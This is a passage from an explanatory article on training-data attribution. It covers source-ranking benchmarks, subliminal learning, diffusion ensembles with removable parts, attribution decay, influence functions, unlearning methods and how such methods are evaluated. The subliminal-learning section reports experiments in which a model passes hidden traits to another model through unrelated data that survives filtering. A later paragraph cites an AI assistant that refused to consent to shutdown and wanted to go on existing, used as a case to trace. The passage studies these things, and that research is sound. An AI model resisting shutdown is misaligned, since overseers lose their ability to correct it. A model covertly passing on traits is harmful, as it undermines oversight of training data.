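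| Form of the question | Best ordinary method | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Key words replaced by unrelated words | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Framed as role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Preceded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Asked indirectly, for example as a riddle | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

The column for ordinary methods overstates how well an investigator would do, because it uses the best of the eleven for each model and form of question, and an investigator wouldn't know in advance which one that was. Even the best method found no valid source in the top ten for 44% of responses to plain questions. MinHash never scored above 0.5%, since a short answer shares little text with a whole article.

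ScoringModel beat the best ordinary method in 41 of the 45 combinations of language model and question form. But it was trained on many responses whose sources the researchers had planted, and someone investigating an ordinary chatbot rarely has such examples.

Li and colleagues don't report how often a decoy outranked a true source, but their stricter measures give some indication. For plain questions to Qwen3-8B, one of the larger models, the best ordinary method ranked a valid source first for 12.5% of responses and in the top five for 39.8%. So for about 27% of responses, another document came first and a valid source ranked second to fifth. Many of the documents that came first were probably decoys, which closely resemble the true sources, but the results don't identify them. ScoringModel ranked a valid source first for 59.5% of responses.

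The benchmark measures whether a document supports an answer, not whether it caused the answer. It treats the article behind each question as the source, and the researchers didn't retrain the models without that article to see whether the response changed. The language models had also trained on the decoys, so a decoy may have influenced a response and still count as a wrong match. Li and colleagues say a high rank is "not a definitive causal claim about model training or generation".

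### Subliminal learning: influence without likeness

The true sources in FakeWiki at least contain the answers. In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, the source has no visible connection with the output. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. After removing outputs that referred to the trait, they trained a copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that the student then chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. A similarity search on the student's answer would look for texts about owls, but the number sequences contain no words.

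Gisler and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary sentences, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student. They instructed the teacher to love dolphins, had it paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals, and filtered out paraphrases that changed the meaning. They trained one student on 10,000 of these paraphrases and another on paraphrases from a teacher without the instructions. The first student named the dolphin 19.1 points more often than the second. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles and under 4 points for the three other animals they tried.

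The researchers then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase sentences that insulted dolphins. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. When the other teacher paraphrased the same insults, the preference hardly changed, going from 31.8% before training to 34.4% after. Both sets of paraphrases had the same meaning, so a search by meaning would rate them about equally close to the answer "dolphin", although only one set had changed the student's preference much.

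Abilities can spread in a similar way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was very good at counting letters answered unrelated instructions, and a student trained on those answers became 16.8 points more accurate at counting letters. A student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions didn't improve.

The signal seems to depend on accidental features of the model rather than on hidden associations, such as a cat-loving teacher writing more nines because cats have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, reasoned that random noise in the weights would weaken a signal that relied on such associations. When they added the same noise to teacher and student, the effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. They point out that even someone who traced the behaviour to the right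 data would not understand the connection.

Part of the signal can be as simple as how often the teacher used each number. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, made artificial sequences that matched the teacher's only in these frequencies. The sequences kept 40–92% of the effect in small Pythia models, but 5–36% in OLMo models.

The effect is much weaker when teacher and student are different models. Tang and colleagues counted how many students developed a stronger preference than every student in a control group. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% did, with a median increase of 35.3 points. When the models had started from different random weights and been trained on their data in a different order, 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap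 after training two students on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. A Qwen student named the cat in 57–80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that it depends on LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The effect disappeared in their experiments when they trained all the weights, but Tang and colleagues found it after training all the weights of a small Pythia model. Nief and colleagues also showed that the effect depends on the prompt. One student model named the wolf in 97.9% of answers when the opening instruction matched the one used in training, but in 0.9% when the instruction named a different chatbot.

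These experiments planted a trait on purpose, so they don't show how often ordinary outputs have such sources. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) reports that the effect usually requires tens of thousands of examples, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) found that it shrinks as unrelated numbers replace more of the teacher's. Removing a single sequence would therefore probably make no measurable difference.

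Methods that estimate influence from a model's gradients don't rely on likeness, so they might find this data. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* They ranked the number sequences by estimated influence, divided the ranking into tenths and trained a new student on each tenth. With a Qwen model, the preference for dogs fell almost steadily from the highest-ranked tenth to the lowest, but the pattern for elephants was much less regular. With an OLMo model, the rankings of whole sequences were no better than chance for any animal except the dog.

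## Removing the matched source and generating again

The most direct test of whether a model needed a matched source follows the counterfactual definition by removing the source from the training data, retraining the model, and generating with the same prompt and noise. If the same picture comes out, the model could make it without the source.

If the retrained model produces a different picture, the missing source may not be the reason. Training normally starts from random weights and uses the examples in random order, so even two models trained on the same data can turn the same noise into different pictures. In one experiment, Dai and Gifford (2024) controlled for this in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* by giving every retrained model the same starting weights and the same batches of examples, with an all-black picture in place of the removed one. An investigator without that much control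 can retrain separately with only an unrelated source removed and see how much the picture changes. The change from removing the matched source counts as evidence for that source only if it is clearly larger than the change from removing the unrelated one.

### The cost of retraining

Testing one named source takes one extra training run, but showing that no source mattered takes a run for every source. The largest art collection in the 2024 experiments held 50,000 pictures by 2,108 artists, and training a single model on it took a few days. At three days per run, retraining once for each artist would take more than 17 years if the runs were done one after another. Retraining once for each picture would take about 400 years.

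Most researchers therefore estimate the effect of removing a source rather than actually removing it. Dai and Gifford instead designed a model from which they could remove any source without retraining. In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Gifford calls this the first exact method for doing so efficiently on a large scale.

### An ensemble with removable parts

The design, called a diffusion ensemble, consists of several separate diffusion models that generate each picture together. It works as follows:

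1. The developer gives every source a code, which is a row of ones and zeros with one digit for each part of the ensemble. No two sources have the same code, and all codes contain the same number of ones.
2. Each part trains separately, on only those sources that have a one in its position.
3. To generate a picture, all the parts look at the same noisy image and predict the noise in it. The program averages their predictions, removes that much noise and repeats the process until the picture is finished.
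4. To remove a source, the developer switches off every part that trained on it and generates again with the same prompt and noise, averaging the predictions of the parts that remain.

With four parts and two ones in each code, there are exactly six codes, enough for six sources.

| Source | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
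| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Parts 1 and 2 were trained on source A, so the developer removes A by switching them off. Part 3 was trained on B, D and F, and part 4 on C, E and F, so these two parts still cover all five other sources. The same is true whichever source the developer removes.

This works because every code has the same number of ones. If some source had the code 1000, removing A would also remove that source. When every source is in the same number of parts, one source's parts can all be among another's only if their codes are identical, which the first step rules out.

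An ensemble of n parts, with n even, can handle n!/((n/2)!)² sources, a number that nearly doubles with each added part. The number of parts needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of sources.

| Sources | Models to train, with retraining | Fewest parts in an ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 4 |
| 744 | 745 | 12 |
| 50,000 | 50,001 | 19 |
| 1 million | 1,000,001 | 23 |
| 1 billion | 1,000,000,001 | 33 |

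Most of the ensembles in the 2024 preprint had 22 parts, each trained on about half the data.

A full test of one picture is still slow, because it means generating the picture again for every source. In the preprint this took a few minutes for 256 sources and a few days for 50,000. With a billion sources and one second per picture, it would take almost 32 years. Checking a single named source requires generating only one more picture.

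Averaging several models could have produced poor pictures, so Dai and Gifford also trained 24 ordinary diffusion models on the same data. They compared the ensembles with the ordinary models using a standard quality score, which measures how much a set of generated pictures differs from a set of real ones. The scores rarely differed by much more than a factor of two. The ensembles did worse than the ordinary models when there was little training data, often producing blurry pictures, and tended to do better when there was more. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026), a study of averaged diffusion models, found that averaging generally improved how well the models fit the data but did not consistently improve how the pictures looked.

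Switching off a source's parts also removes half the ensemble and changes the balance among the other sources. In the small example, removing A leaves F in both remaining parts and every other source in only one. Some of the change in a picture may therefore come from the missing parts rather than the missing source. This makes a large change weaker evidence that the source mattered, and a small change stronger evidence that it didn't matter much.

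The other imperfection affects the art experiments. Many image generators save computation by working on a compressed version of each picture. A separate network called an autoencoder produces this version and later turns it back into a full picture. For paintings, Dai and Gifford used the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, and they note that its vast training data may overlap with theirs. Switching off parts of the ensemble doesn't remove what the autoencoder learned from any shared paintings. To avoid this problem in some of the face experiments, they trained their own autoencoder on separate pictures.

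The developer has to build the ensemble before any question about an output arises. The method cannot remove a source from an ordinary image generator that has already finished training.

### Two measures

The counterfactual radius of a generated picture y is the largest change that any single removal causes:

r(y) = maxₛ d(y, y₋ₛ)

As before, y₋ₛ is the picture generated without source s, and d is the distance between it and the original picture. If the radius is small, no source made much difference by itself. If the radius is zero, the model produces the same picture whichever source is removed, and Dai and Gifford call the picture unattributable.

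The false attribution rate measures how often a similarity search attributes a generated picture to a source that the picture didn't depend on. For each picture, the search finds the closest training item and attributes the picture to that item's source. The researchers then remove that source, generate again, and search the full collection, including the removed items. If the new picture's closest match still comes from that source, they count the attribution as false, because the model produced the picture without training on that source.

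The new picture might match something else for reasons unrelated to the removal. To correct for this, the researchers also remove a randomly chosen source that the search did not name. Let p₁ be the probability that the match stays the same after they remove the named source, and p₂ the probability that it stays the same after they remove the random one. Then

false attribution rate = p₁ / p₂

with anything above 1 counted as 1. For example, if the match survives 60 of 100 removals of the named source and 80 of 100 random removals, the rate is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75.

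The formula assumes that the match survives removal of the named source only if the attribution was wrong and no unrelated disturbance changed the match, and that these two conditions are roughly independent. Then p₁ equals the probability of a wrong attribution times p₂, so dividing p₁ by p₂ gives that probability.

### Attribution decay

For the 2026 paper, Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections of digits, clothing, everyday objects, faces and art. A source was a single image in 16 ensembles, all the pictures of one person in six, and all the works of one artist in two.

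The average radius shrank as the training set grew, a pattern they named attribution decay. The decline roughly followed a power law, so each tenfold increase in images divided the radius by about the same factor. The fitted curve accounted for 85% of the variation between ensembles (R²) when they compared pictures pixel by pixel, and 59% when they compared embeddings. The radius also fell within each group of ensembles, whether a source was an image, a person or an artist.

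Several mundane explanations could also produce this trend, and the researchers tested them separately. In each test, the radius was still smaller for the larger training set.

| Possible explanation | Test | Number of training images |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off parts distorts the result | 1,282 ordinary models, all but two of them retrained without one image | 256 and 1,024 |
| In a larger set, each source is a smaller share of the data | Data divided into 96 groups, so that each removal took away the same share | 256 to 8,192 |
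| Images in smaller sets get more repetitions during training | The same number of repetitions for every image | 10,627 and 162,770 |
| The effect occurs only without a prompt | Generation from text prompts | 712 to 162,770 |

The 1,282 models are the best evidence that the trend isn't limited to ensembles, but they cover only small sets of handwritten digits. Averaging many models could make an ensemble less sensitive to any one image than a single large model. We can't tell from a comparison at 1,024 digits whether this matters for 162,770 faces.

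The choice of distance measure also matters. In the 2024 preprint's results for 23 ensembles, the decline was clear for pixel distance but not statistically significant at the 5% level for two of four other measures. The 2026 paper reports a significant decline under all four of its measures.

Completely unattributable pictures were rare in the one experiment where researchers looked for them. They trained an ensemble on handwritten digits using only black and white pixels, so that two pictures could be exactly identical. Of 3,731 generated digits, 14 (about 0.4%) were completely unattributable, with a radius of zero. According to the preprint, each removal took out one of 190 random groups of about 316 digits, not a single digit. But each group had been in only two of the ensemble's 20 parts, so a removal left far more of the model intact than in the main experiments.

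For ordinary pictures, "unattributable" therefore means that every change is too small to matter, and the preprint leaves the user to choose the threshold.

### How often the closest match fails the test

The false attribution rate rose with the size of the training set, with both pixel and embedding comparison. Dai and Gifford also trained two series of 62 ensembles on growing sets of handwritten digits and clothing pictures, to separate the effect of size from differences between collections. They tested 1,024 outputs from each ensemble. The rate rose almost without interruption in both series, though at different speeds. In the Kaptur commentary *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, Paul Melcher, who has worked in image licensing for more than 20 years, describes the rate as rising toward 1.0.

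An ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks generated a picture whose closest match by pixels was *Man in Prayer*, a painting from the 1400s that may be by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. When the researchers removed everything by Campin, the model produced a significantly different picture. An ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks generated a picture closest to *View of Castel Gandolfo*, by the 18th-century painter Thomas Jones. Removing everything by Jones left the picture largely unchanged.

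The second match would have looked just as good in a search tool, but the model didn't need Jones's work. The two cases aren't a controlled comparison because the collections contain different kinds of art, and the first averages fewer than two works per artist while the second averages about 24. The evidence for the trend comes from the many ensembles, and the paintings illustrate it in single cases.

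In very small models too, the training images most similar to an output can differ from those that influenced it most. In the preprint, Dai and Gifford trained one model on 384 images of handwritten digits, and 384 more models that each left out one of those images. They then generated 1,024 new digits and listed, for each, the eight training images that looked most like it and the eight whose removal had changed it most. The two lists shared at least one image for 283 of the new digits, compared with 159 expected by chance.

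So similarity carried some information about influence. But in 741 cases, or 72%, the lists had nothing in common, although there were only 384 digits to choose from. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because a ranking by influence means little when all the changes are tiny. When the researchers switched off parts of an ensemble instead of retraining, the lists overlapped in 272 cases. Retraining and switching off parts of an ensemble therefore agree with similarity to about the same extent, but they may not pick out the same training digits.

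In larger training sets, even this weak connection faded. The researchers ranked all the sources by how much removing them changed a picture, then checked where the most similar-looking source ranked. With small sets, it was usually near the top. As the sets grew, it could increasingly fall anywhere in the ranking.

### When several sources would each be enough

In MIT's announcement, Dai says that if removing a piece of data doesn't change the output, "that piece of data didn't affect the output". If the same is true of every other piece, he adds, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one of them.

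The experiments support a narrower conclusion, that the model did not need any single source as long as it had the others. Suppose a model draws a red stripe on a lighthouse if its training data include photograph A or photograph B. Removing only one photograph has no effect, so leave-one-out testing gives neither any credit, but removing both would eliminate the stripe. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it is a well-known problem for the idea that an effect would not have happened without its cause.

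In a diffusion ensemble, about half the parts have usually trained on any given source. Their predictions go into the average at every step of generation, so they help make the picture even when switching them off hardly changes it. A small change shows that the remaining parts would have predicted much the same thing.

The false attribution rate has the same weakness. If a search names photograph A and the developer removes it, the model still draws the stripe because of B, and the search may well name A again. The attribution then counts as false, although the test has shown only that the picture didn't depend on A, not that A contributed nothing. Kaptur treats these two findings as the same when it concludes that the nearest match "is almost never the actual cause" in models trained on tens of thousands of images.

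The Shapley value, from game theory, gives sources credit even when they could replace one another. A source's credit is the average change it makes when the sources are added one at a time, taken over every possible order. In half the orders, A is added before B and the stripe appears, and in the other half A is added after B and changes nothing. A and B therefore each get a credit of ½. With 10,000 interchangeable photographs, each would get only 1/10,000, but the credits would still add up to 1, whereas under leave-one-out they would add up to 0.

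*Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2024) describes several methods based on this idea. They train models on many subsets of the data and compare the models trained with an item to those trained without it. This takes even more training than leave-one-out. A set of only 20 sources has more than a million subsets, so in practice researchers can train on only a sample of them.

The diffusion ensemble doesn't easily resolve the objection, because its guarantee covers only one removal at a time. In the four-part example, removing A and B together switches off parts 1, 2 and 3. Part 4 was not trained on D, so D's influence is lost too. Removing A and F switches off the whole ensemble. With 22 parts, removing two sources typically leaves five or six parts, and removing ten almost always leaves none. The preprint lists the lack of combined removals as a limitation. To remove a group of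 sources, a developer has to define the group before training and give it a single code.

### Removing groups

In the preprint, Dai and Gifford treated each of the ten digits as one source and, separately, did the same with ten kinds of clothing. They removed each source and counted how often that digit or kind of clothing appeared among 5,100 generated pictures. Removed kinds generally appeared less often, both when they switched off parts of a model and when they retrained an ordinary one. The exception was pullovers, which seemed to become more common after retraining, but the researchers suspect that their automatic classifier mistook other clothes for pullovers. So removing every picture of a seven can reduce how many sevens a model generates, even if removing any single one does not noticeably change its output.

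The number of images removed matters less than whether similar ones remain. In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues at Sony AI (2026) removed a random 40% of the training data and retrained from scratch. In the examples they show, the pictures generated from the same noise stayed very similar. Removing a random 40% of a set of digits leaves most of the sevens in place, whereas removing all the sevens takes away only about a tenth of the digits. This also limits one of the checks on attribution decay, because its 96 groups were random and each removal left plenty of examples of every digit.

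An investigator also can't find a group's effect by adding up the effects of its members. In the lighthouse example, removing either photograph alone has no effect, but removing both removes the stripe. *GUDA* explains that groups interact because the model learns shared features from them. It therefore compares a model trained on everything with one trained without a whole group, such as an artistic style, and measures how much worse the second model accounts for the picture. *GUDA* found that average similarity to each group could produce a reasonable overall ranking, but was typically worse at identifying the group that mattered most.

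Even this comparison is incomplete for a large model. When retraining from scratch costs too much, researchers start every version from the same pretrained weights and remove the group only from the later training, so every version keeps what the model had already learned from similar pictures.

Dai and Gifford accept much of this. They say their results concern attribution to a single image, person or artist and don't rule out attribution to larger groups, though they doubt that refining group methods will lead back to individuals. They suggest that attribution decays because of redundancy. If the features a model needs are spread over many training images, the model can lose any one image and keep the features. They note that attribution always succeeds if the entire training set counts as one source, but they consider it an open question whether a useful unit exists between an artist and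 the whole set.

If their explanation is right, removing duplicates from the training data should reduce redundancy and make outputs easier to attribute, but they haven't tested this. Developers usually remove duplicates for a different reason, to prevent copying.

Dai made a similar point when Yavuz (2026) interviewed him for *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*. He said that if developers removed every artwork, "then obviously the model wouldn't exist". Yavuz also asked whether a model could still produce something like David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* if its training data contained none of Hockney's work. Dai called such cases speculative but thought a model could do this if traces of the painting remained in the data, for example in parodies or in photographs that show it in the background.

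In that case the developer would have removed Hockney's files but not everything that derives from his painting. Kaptur likewise distinguishes removing a file from removing the work, which survives in reproductions, crops and descriptions. If the model still draws the same recognizable copy of a particular painting after the removal, it must have had more than one source for that painting.

### Larger models, copied pictures and text

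The largest training set in these experiments had 162,770 images, while Dai and Gifford say that many commercial models train on up to about a billion, some 6,000 times as many. They expect outputs to be even less attributable at that scale. In the preprint, they extended the fitted curve to 100 million images and got a radius too small for a viewer to notice. That is plausible if redundancy keeps growing with the data, but commercial collections also contain obscure subjects with only a few pictures each. An image generated from a prompt for one of those subjects could depend heavily on a single source.

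A trend in the average is also weak evidence about exceptional pictures. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery*, Somepalli (2023) identified cases where Stable Diffusion copied from its training images. Dai and Gifford cite earlier research in which models trained on about a billion images produced near-identical copies at a rate of around one in a million, and they accept that such outputs may be attributable. Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* missed this exception when it reported that removing an artist's work from the training data would not change an output, even one that looked exactly like that work.

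Dai and Gifford propose using the radius as a filter. A developer with a diffusion ensemble could generate pictures until one has a radius below some threshold, which would guarantee that it didn't depend on any single source. The guarantee can fail if copies of the same picture are counted as different sources. For example, a photographer's picture might be in the collection under her own name and also under the name of a website that reposted it. Removing either source leaves the other, so the model might reproduce the photograph exactly and the copy could still pass the filter. To prevent this, the developer would have to find all the copies before training and assign them to one source.

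Dai and Gifford worked only with images. They think attribution decay probably occurs in other kinds of model too, because the redundancy is in the data, not the type of model. But MIT describes whether it extends to large language models as an open question. Decay seems likely for common knowledge, since thousands of documents say that Paris is the capital of France and a model could do without any one of them. But if a fact appears in only one document, a model trained without that document could only guess. The invented facts in the experiment by Yu and colleagues were close to this case.

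## Estimating influence without retraining

An investigator who has no diffusion ensemble and can't retrain the model has to estimate how removing an item from the training collection would have changed the output. This usually takes much less computing than retraining, and one calculation can score every item in the collection.

### The influence function

Most estimates derive from the influence function, a formula for the effect of giving one training item slightly more or less weight. Frank Hampel introduced it in statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied it to deep learning in 2017. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, set out the derivation. Training looks for the weights θ* that make the average loss as small as possible:

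J(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ)

N is the number of training items, and L(zᵢ, θ) is the model's error on item zᵢ. The effect of removing one item z follows in five steps:

1. Give z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + ε·L(z, θ) instead. Setting ε to −1/N cancels the item's share of the average, which amounts to removing it.
2. At the new minimum the total slope is zero: ∇J(θ) + ε·∇L(z, θ) = 0. The gradient, written ∇, lists how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases.
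3. If the weights move a small distance Δ away from θ*, the gradient of J changes from zero to about HΔ. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction.
4. Substituting this into step 2 gives HΔ + ε·∇L(z, θ*) ≈ 0, so the weights move by Δ ≈ −ε·H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*).
5. Let f(θ) be the model's loss on the output under study. Moving the weights by Δ changes it by about ∇f(θ*)ᵀΔ.

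With ε = −1/N, the estimated change in the loss on the output is

(1/N) · ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

A positive result means the model would fit the output less well without z, and a negative result means it would fit it better. The result is large when training on z and training on the output would push the weights in the same direction. The inverse Hessian reduces the effect of directions in which the loss curves sharply, because the rest of the data constrains the weights in those directions.

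### A model with one weight

A hypothetical model draws harbours and has a single weight θ, the height of the horizon as a percentage of the picture's height. Its loss on a picture with a horizon at height h is ½(θ − h)². The horizons in its ten training pictures average 50, so training sets θ to θ* = 50. The second derivative of this loss is 1, so H = 1.

Random noise in the generator has produced a picture with its horizon at 60. The loss on that output is ½(50 − 60)² = 50, and its gradient is 50 − 60 = −10. One training picture has its horizon at 68, which gives a gradient of 50 − 68 = −18. The formula predicts that removing this training picture would raise the loss by (1/10) × (−10) × 1 × (−18) = 18.

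The prediction is easy to check in a model this small. The other nine horizons average (500 − 68)/9 = 48, so the loss becomes ½(48 − 60)² = 72, a rise of 22. The table includes two more training pictures.

| Horizon in the removed picture | Predicted change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | +10 | +11.7 |
| 68 | +18 | +22 |
| 32 | −18 | −18 |

Most predictions are slightly off because the formula treats curves as straight lines. The error shrinks as the training set grows and each item matters less. The picture with its horizon at 60 is identical to the output by this measure, but the picture at 68 has more influence because it raises the average more.

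### Approximations for large models

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, far too many to compute and invert. Earlier researchers avoided building the full matrix by estimating the effect of its inverse iteratively, but this could take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. Grosse and colleagues used a faster approximation called EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

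EK-FAC treats the layers of the network as if they didn't interact, so each layer has its own smaller table. It also assumes that the numbers entering a layer are statistically independent of the error signals at its output. Each layer's table then splits into two factors, which a program can invert separately. For example, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and a table of a trillion entries, but each factor has only a million. Finally, EK-FAC corrects the approximation by using training data to remeasure the curvature along each of the million directions that the factors define.

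Calculating a gradient for every training text would also have taken too much compute, so Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the training corpus. One way they chose the texts was to filter by word overlap with the output. Such a filter can discard influential texts that share no words with the output, and a similarity search would miss those texts too.

In one example, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down and wrote that it would like to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts shared phrases such as "continue existing" with this answer but were about other subjects, such as bishops in colonial America. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top texts included a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert. They shared few words with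 the answer but had a related theme. In general, influence was spread over many texts rather than concentrated in a few.

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) multiplies every gradient by a random matrix, which shortens it to a manageable list of numbers while roughly preserving how well any two gradients align. It then replaces the Hessian with a small matrix built from these shortened gradients. Because training is partly random, TRAK also averages the scores over several separately trained models.

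An operator can store the shortened gradients and reuse them for every new output, much like an index of embeddings, but they take up considerable space. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues stored 65,536 numbers for each of 365 million passages, which took up 87 terabytes.

### Making the model forget the output

The influence formula gives the same value if the output and the training item trade places, provided f is the loss the model was trained on. A researcher can therefore train the model to forget the output and see which training items its loss rises on, instead of removing each training item and checking the effect on the output. One short round of unlearning gives an estimate for every item in the collection.

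In *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning* (2025), Choi, Koo and colleagues at Sony AI applied this to a music generator trained on 115,000 tracks. They adjusted the model's weights to increase its loss on a generated track, while keeping the weights that mattered for the rest of the music closer to their original values. They then scored each training track by how much the model's loss on it rose. The adjustment took about 20 minutes on one high-end processor, and computing the loss on every training track took about five hours on eight of them, for a total of around 40 processor-hours per generated track.

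To test the method, they made the model forget 40 training tracks, one at a time, and checked whether the forgotten track ranked as the most affected. At first the results for short tracks were poor, because the model had trained on recordings padded with silence and was mostly forgetting the silence. The average rank of the forgotten track was about 6,600, and it became 1.0 after the researchers excluded the padding from the unlearning step.

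This check is useful for catching errors, but it is easy to pass. A method can correctly identify the track that was just unlearned and still be wrong about which tracks influenced a new piece. Choi and colleagues didn't retrain the generator without the top-scoring tracks.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for text called DABGO. It makes two altered copies of the model, one trained to forget the generated text and one trained to reproduce it better, and ranks the training texts by the difference between the two copies' losses on them. Combining both directions worked better than using either alone.

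*GUDA* also uses unlearning, but it unlearns groups of training data instead of the output. For each group, it trains a copy of the finished model to behave as if the group had been absent from the training data. The copy learns to denoise noisy pictures from that group towards similar pictures from the remaining groups. If the model uses text prompts, the copy learns to respond to a prompt for the unwanted style as the original model would respond to a prompt for the same subject in another style. An extra term in the training objective keeps the copy's other predictions close to the original's. The copy then takes the place of a model retrained without the group, and the developer can reuse it for any number of outputs.

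### The linear datamodeling score

A list of influential texts can look convincing and still be wrong, so researchers need to compare estimates with the results of actual retraining. Park and colleagues proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS) for this purpose. To compute it for one output, a researcher does the following:

1. Draw m random subsets S₁, …, Sₘ of the training data, all the same size.
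2. Train a model on each subset and record its result fⱼ on the output, such as its loss.
3. Predict each result by adding up the attribution scores τᵢ of the items in that subset: gⱼ = Σ τᵢ, summed over the items i in Sⱼ.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions g₁, …, gₘ and the results f₁, …, fₘ.

A score of 1 means the method put the retrained models in exactly the right order, and a score near 0 means it did no better than guessing. Park and colleagues say that 100 to 500 models are enough for a good estimate. Training that many is affordable for small models but far too expensive for a leading commercial one.

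Because the LDS compares only rankings, a method can score high even if its estimates are far too large or too small. This is harmless if the user only wants to know which items mattered most, but it is a problem if someone wants to divide money in proportion to the estimates.

For years, even the best methods had low scores on neural networks. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) raised these scores by computing the influence function exactly. It works backwards through the training run, adding up how much each item's weight affected the result at each step. It doesn't need a Hessian or assume that training reached a minimum.

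The researchers tested MAGIC by removing a random 1% of the training data. For a small image classifier, its predictions had an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the older methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, the LDS was 0.97, while the older methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predicted losses were also close in size to the true ones, whereas those from TRAK and EK-FAC weren't of the right order of magnitude. MAGIC became less accurate when the researchers removed 20% of the data, because the straight-line approximation holds only for small changes.

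MAGIC also predicts how a particular model would have turned out with different training data, whereas older methods estimate how a newly trained model would behave on average. To do this, Ilyas and Engstrom keep the starting weights and the order of the data fixed. Their kind of prediction is the relevant one for an investigator with one output from one model.

Scoring one output with MAGIC takes three to five times as much computing as training the model. Retraining without one named source takes a single run, so it is the better choice for someone who wants to know about one drawing. MAGIC is more useful when there are many possible sources and few outputs. It also requires a training procedure in which small changes to the data have smooth effects, and many standard procedures need adjusting first. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps before starting the calculation, but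 the scores then leave out the effect of the data from those steps.

### Image generators: influence against similarity

Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023), in *The Journey, Not the Destination*, compared TRAK on diffusion models with two kinds of similarity search, one based on pixels and the other on CLIP, a widely used image encoder. They trained models on 100 random halves of two image collections and measured how well each method predicted the results at different steps of image generation. Pixel similarity was competitive on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, especially in the early steps. Only TRAK made useful predictions throughout generation on both collections.

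They also removed the 200, 500 or 1,000 top-ranked training images for a generated picture, retrained the model and used the retrained model for part of the generation process. Removing the images TRAK ranked highest always changed the results more than removing the most similar images did.

Georgiev and colleagues also found that training images resembling a generated picture can have steered the model away from it. TRAK gives such steering a negative score, and the images with negative scores looked increasingly like the picture late in the generation process. When the model was generating a horse, for example, they began to include horses once it was nearly certain that the picture would show one. The researchers suggest that these images were then pushing against details that were still undecided, such as the horse's colour.

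GUDA's newer tests are less favourable to TRAK. One test used the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10 as groups, and the other used 16 artistic styles on which the researchers had fine-tuned Stable Diffusion. They retrained without each group in turn to find which one mattered most for each generated picture, then counted how often a method picked the same group.

| Method | Correct group, objects | Correct group, styles | Computing time, objects |
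|---|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 72.7% | 45.6% | 2 hours |
| DAS, a gradient method for diffusion models | 71.6% | not tested | 35 hours |
| CLIP similarity | 66.2% | 33.8% | under a minute |
| D-TRAK, a variant of TRAK | 60.9% | not tested | 31 hours |
| TRAK | 11.8% | not tested | 31 hours |
| Forgetting the output | not tested | 4.7% | not tested |
| Guessing | 10.0% | 6.3% | none |

Retraining took 208 hours for the objects, about 100 times as long as GUDA. CLIP similarity came within seven percentage points of GUDA on objects and beat two of the three gradient methods. So similarity was a fair guide to which group mattered when the groups were as different as ships and horses, but a poorer one for artistic styles.

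TRAK's poor result is surprising after its success in the earlier experiments, but the two tests differ. Georgiev and colleagues checked predictions for mixed sets of images, while GUDA added up the scores of individual images to rank whole classes. Forgetting the output also did poorly when scores were added up this way, but that doesn't show that it fails at ranking single items, which Sony AI used it to do for music.

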